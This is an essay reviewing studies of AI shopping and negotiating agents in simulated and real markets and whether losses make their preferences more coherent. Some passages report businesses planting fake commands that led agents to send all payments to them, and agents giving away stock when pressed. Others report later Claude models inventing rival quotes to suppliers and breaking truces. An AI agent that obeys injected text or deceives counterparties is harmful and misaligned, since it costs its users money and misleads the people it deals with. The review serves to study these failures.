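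Consumer markets support one part of Bales's case. Firms earn large sums from customers whose preferences may be coherent, by hiding prices and relying on people to forget. A developer protecting an AI shopper from such firms would do better to teach it to look for fees than to check it for circular preferences. If developers respond mainly to the losses they see, their AI systems might become much better informed without becoming much more coherent.

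The few cases of real inconsistency provide the most direct evidence on coherence, and it is mixed. When experimenters ran money pumps on people with inconsistent preferences between bets, the inconsistencies nearly disappeared in some experiments but stayed as common as before in another. The payday borrowers in Indiana were still present-biased, though they were nearly right about how biased they were. Paying fees may have taught them about their bias without changing it. However, the borrowers had no way to retrain themselves, while an AI's developers might be able to retrain it.

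## Are AI agents exploited in markets, and does that change them?

Companies now sell AI agents that shop and negotiate for people, and researchers have tested them in simulated markets and a few real ones. Most are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools such as a web browser or a way to pay. They lose money through avoidable mistakes, but seldom through anything like a money pump.

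### Shopping agents that overpay

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed an agent eight products. In some trials the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the discount was 1 per cent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper product more than 63 per cent of the time and GPT-4o about 25 per cent. Both models made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10 per cent, so the cause looks more like inattention than odd preferences. Both are now long out of date.

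A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. All the main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. This makes their choices inconsistent, because an agent that favours the first column can reverse its choice when two products swap places. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more a seller can charge an AI agent after adding one sentence to a product description. They showed the agent two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. With six of the sentences, the agent chose the product at least 95 per cent of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6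 to 21.4 per cent. The main model tested was GPT-4o, and most of the models were already old by 2026.

Some of that premium may be reasonable. If 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is some evidence of its quality, and if they didn't, the agent has been given a false belief. It is harder to defend paying more for a product because it is listed with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" rather than "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", since the two mean the same thing. Yet the first wording produced one of the largest premiums.

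In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation built mainly by Microsoft researchers, AI agents looked for restaurants and contractors for customers, and other agents represented the businesses. Every model tended to take the first offer it received. First offers won 60 to 100 per cent of the time and third offers hardly ever, so a business gained more from replying quickly than from charging less. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred also reduced the benefit to customers, by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4 per cent with GPT-4o.

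Some businesses in the simulation also cheated, using fake awards, invented health scares about competitors, or text disguised as a command to the customer's agent. GPT-4o and two small models often obeyed the fake commands and sent all their payments to the business that wrote them. This is over-compliance, which has little to do with how an agent ranks restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick, but in some conditions it always took the first offer.

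*DECEPTICON* (2025) suggests that stronger reasoning and planning might make an agent easier to steer with dark patterns, which are web designs that push people into choices they don't want. In the Microsoft simulation, however, stronger models generally resisted manipulation better.

### Losses at the bargaining table

Agents can also lose money without anyone tricking them. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a negotiation in which a buyer accepted a price of 55 for something worth 41.4 to it, although it had recommended rejecting the offer in its own written reasoning. In another, a GPT-5.1 buyer believed a false claim about costs from a seller run by Claude Sonnet 5, but the seller then rejected a final offer of 26, which was above its true cost of 22.4, and neither side gained anything.

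In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time, but took about three rounds. After losses from delay, they kept only about two-thirds of the possible gains, compared with at least 93 per cent for ideally rational bargainers, and no one profited from the difference.

Nearly every model in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) captured more of the gains as a seller than as a buyer. This could be a bias in the models or a result of how the test sets its price limits.

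The best evidence from real goods comes from *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an AI agent with $100 to spend and a list of the employee's belongings to sell. The agents bargained without consulting the employees. In the market whose trades the employees actually carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals.

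Anthropic also ran two versions in which each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

Haiku's users didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher prices aggressive sellers had asked for.

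It isn't clear how much of this counts as exploitation. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 may still be glad to be rid of it. But Haiku also priced a lab-grown ruby at $40 and sold it for $35, while Opus priced it at $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid. Haiku seems to have had a false belief about what people would pay.

### How Anthropic repaired a losing shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows what can happen after an agent loses money. Early that year, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and named the agent Claudius.

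Employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The losses seem to have come from not checking costs and from agreeing too readily, which Anthropic suspected was a result of training Claude to be a helpful assistant.

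One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed, announced that it would drop discount codes, and was offering them again within days. This looks a little like a gym member breaking a resolution, but Claudius also had trouble remembering things, and customers kept asking for discounts.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. They also let it see what it had paid for each item and told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses largely disappeared. Anthropic counted this required research among the most effective changes.

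Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, but this change worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so some of the generosity shifted to refunds and store credits.

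The fix was mostly a new procedure around the agent, much like the automatic payments that stopped British cardholders from paying late. The newer models probably helped too, but Anthropic had not trained them to run a shop or added new defences against manipulation. Several changes overlapped, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the fall in losses doesn't show how much each change helped.

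Claudius remained easy to persuade. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee pointed out that American law forbids such contracts. When Anthropic lent the system to *The Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

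### Newer models are not always harder to cheat

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current edition, in which an agent runs the business for a year while dealing with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who may try to cheat it. In May 2026 Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly than its predecessors but performed worse, partly because it fell for scam suppliers.

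Anthropic found separately that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agent work, for example against commands hidden in the text it read. Extra safeguards closed the gap in practice, again without changing the model itself.

Later models were more ruthless. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also invented rival quotes and broke 11 truces with competitors. Such behavior complicates training for profit. A developer usually wants an agent that is hard to cheat and doesn't cheat others, and the second aim may keep it from training away every behavior that loses money.

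### Who gains from fixing the agent

A developer can change an agent far more easily than a bank customer can change their own habits, and one fix can reach every user. Grace's conditions for a loss to change an agent are therefore easier to meet, but somebody still has to notice the loss and care about it. Anthropic could see Claudius's accounts, but Haiku's users couldn't tell they were getting worse deals. A developer might therefore win few customers by improving its agent's bargaining unless it also published comparisons.

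A developer that sells only a shopping agent at least avoids the curse of debiasing, because it can charge for helping hotel guests avoid parking fees. A hotel that explains those fees itself may lose money on the guests it educates.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market with AI renters, assistants and sellers. The rental included an extra costing up to $12 unless the renter cancelled it online before a deadline. Renters opened the terms on about 83 per cent of days but cancelled in time on only 36 per cent of rentals. An assistant authorised to cancel for them raised the on-time cancellation rate to 97 per cent. The assistant ran on the same model as the renter, so giving a separate assistant a clear task corrected the mistake without a better model.

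Renters with assistants saved $13.70 a day while sellers' terms stayed fixed, but only $8.70 once sellers could change them, mainly because sellers raised daily rates. Sellers could also have required cancellation by phone, which cut the assistants' success rate to 13 per cent, but few obstructed cancellation in the end, and most earned a badge for openness that attracted renters. People without assistants paid about 38 cents a day more, which may be due to chance. A simpler model based on the same measured behaviour had predicted a difference of $3.60.

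Other sellers can gain more from an agent's weaknesses. Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite product descriptions using competitors' sales data. The products' market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent, but the gain was significant in only a quarter of the experiments.

The company that runs the marketplace may gain even more. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which the platform learned to rank products by what sellers paid for prominence, and sellers learned to write descriptions that swayed the shopping agent. Together they reduced consumers' gains by 37 per cent. Those gains fell by 27 per cent when only the platform adapted, but rose by almost 10 per cent when only the sellers did, because better sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions and the platform still ranked by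 quality.

Affonso modeled the shopping agent as a fixed formula with built-in biases, so the simulation shows why a platform would exploit an agent but not how a developer would respond. An independent developer could advertise an agent that ignores paid rankings, but a company that owns both the marketplace and the agent would lose some of its own revenue by offering one.

### Are language models' choices consistent?

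The agents' losses in these markets came mostly from inattention, false beliefs and over-compliance. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested the consistency of language models' preferences directly by asking the models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. It reported that larger models had more coherent preferences.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of test on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus. A single ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the others correctly 94 per cent of the time on average. But the same preferences did not work as incentives in later behavioural experiments, so a model can express consistent preferences without acting on them.

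Whether an AI agent chooses consistently also depends on which details change between questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but their choices shifted with details that should make no economic difference. A shopping agent could likewise rank prices sensibly and still favour products in the top row.

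*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied a stricter test. Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the test uses the probability of each choice. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, then a single ranking with random noise implies that

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, so 75 per cent would fail the test. Every model tested had significant failures of this kind, more than any single ranking with random noise could explain. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one did.

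This is compatible with the 94 per cent result. In the example, the model's usual choices still rank A first, B second and C third, so one ranking predicts most of them and there is no cycle to exploit. Randomness can still cost the model money. If it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and a penny doesn't affect its choice, a trader can keep offering to swap whichever one it holds for the other, charging a penny per swap. After about five offers on average, a model that started with A will have swapped it for B and back again, paying two pennies in total.

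### Did exploitation make them more consistent?

Nobody took money from the models in these consistency tests, and larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides how often they have been exploited. More capable models may have more coherent preferences because they understand the questions better, or because their training rewards steadier answers. Developers may also have trained some of them on tasks where inconsistency is penalized, but the tests can't separate the effect of those tasks from that of the rest of the training.

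Upgrades don't reliably remove inconsistencies either. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of products to favoring the top row. Newer models in their tests made fewer mistakes about price, but the researchers compared finished models and did not retrain any model on its own losses.

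In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one in a market where traders profit from its inconsistent choices and the other in a similar market without such traders. They would then compare how consistently the two copies chose between things that neither market had sold. None of the market studies here did anything like this. Bansal and colleagues, for example, did not require their agents to learn from past trades, so an agent that overpaid for one meal had no reason to choose the next one differently.
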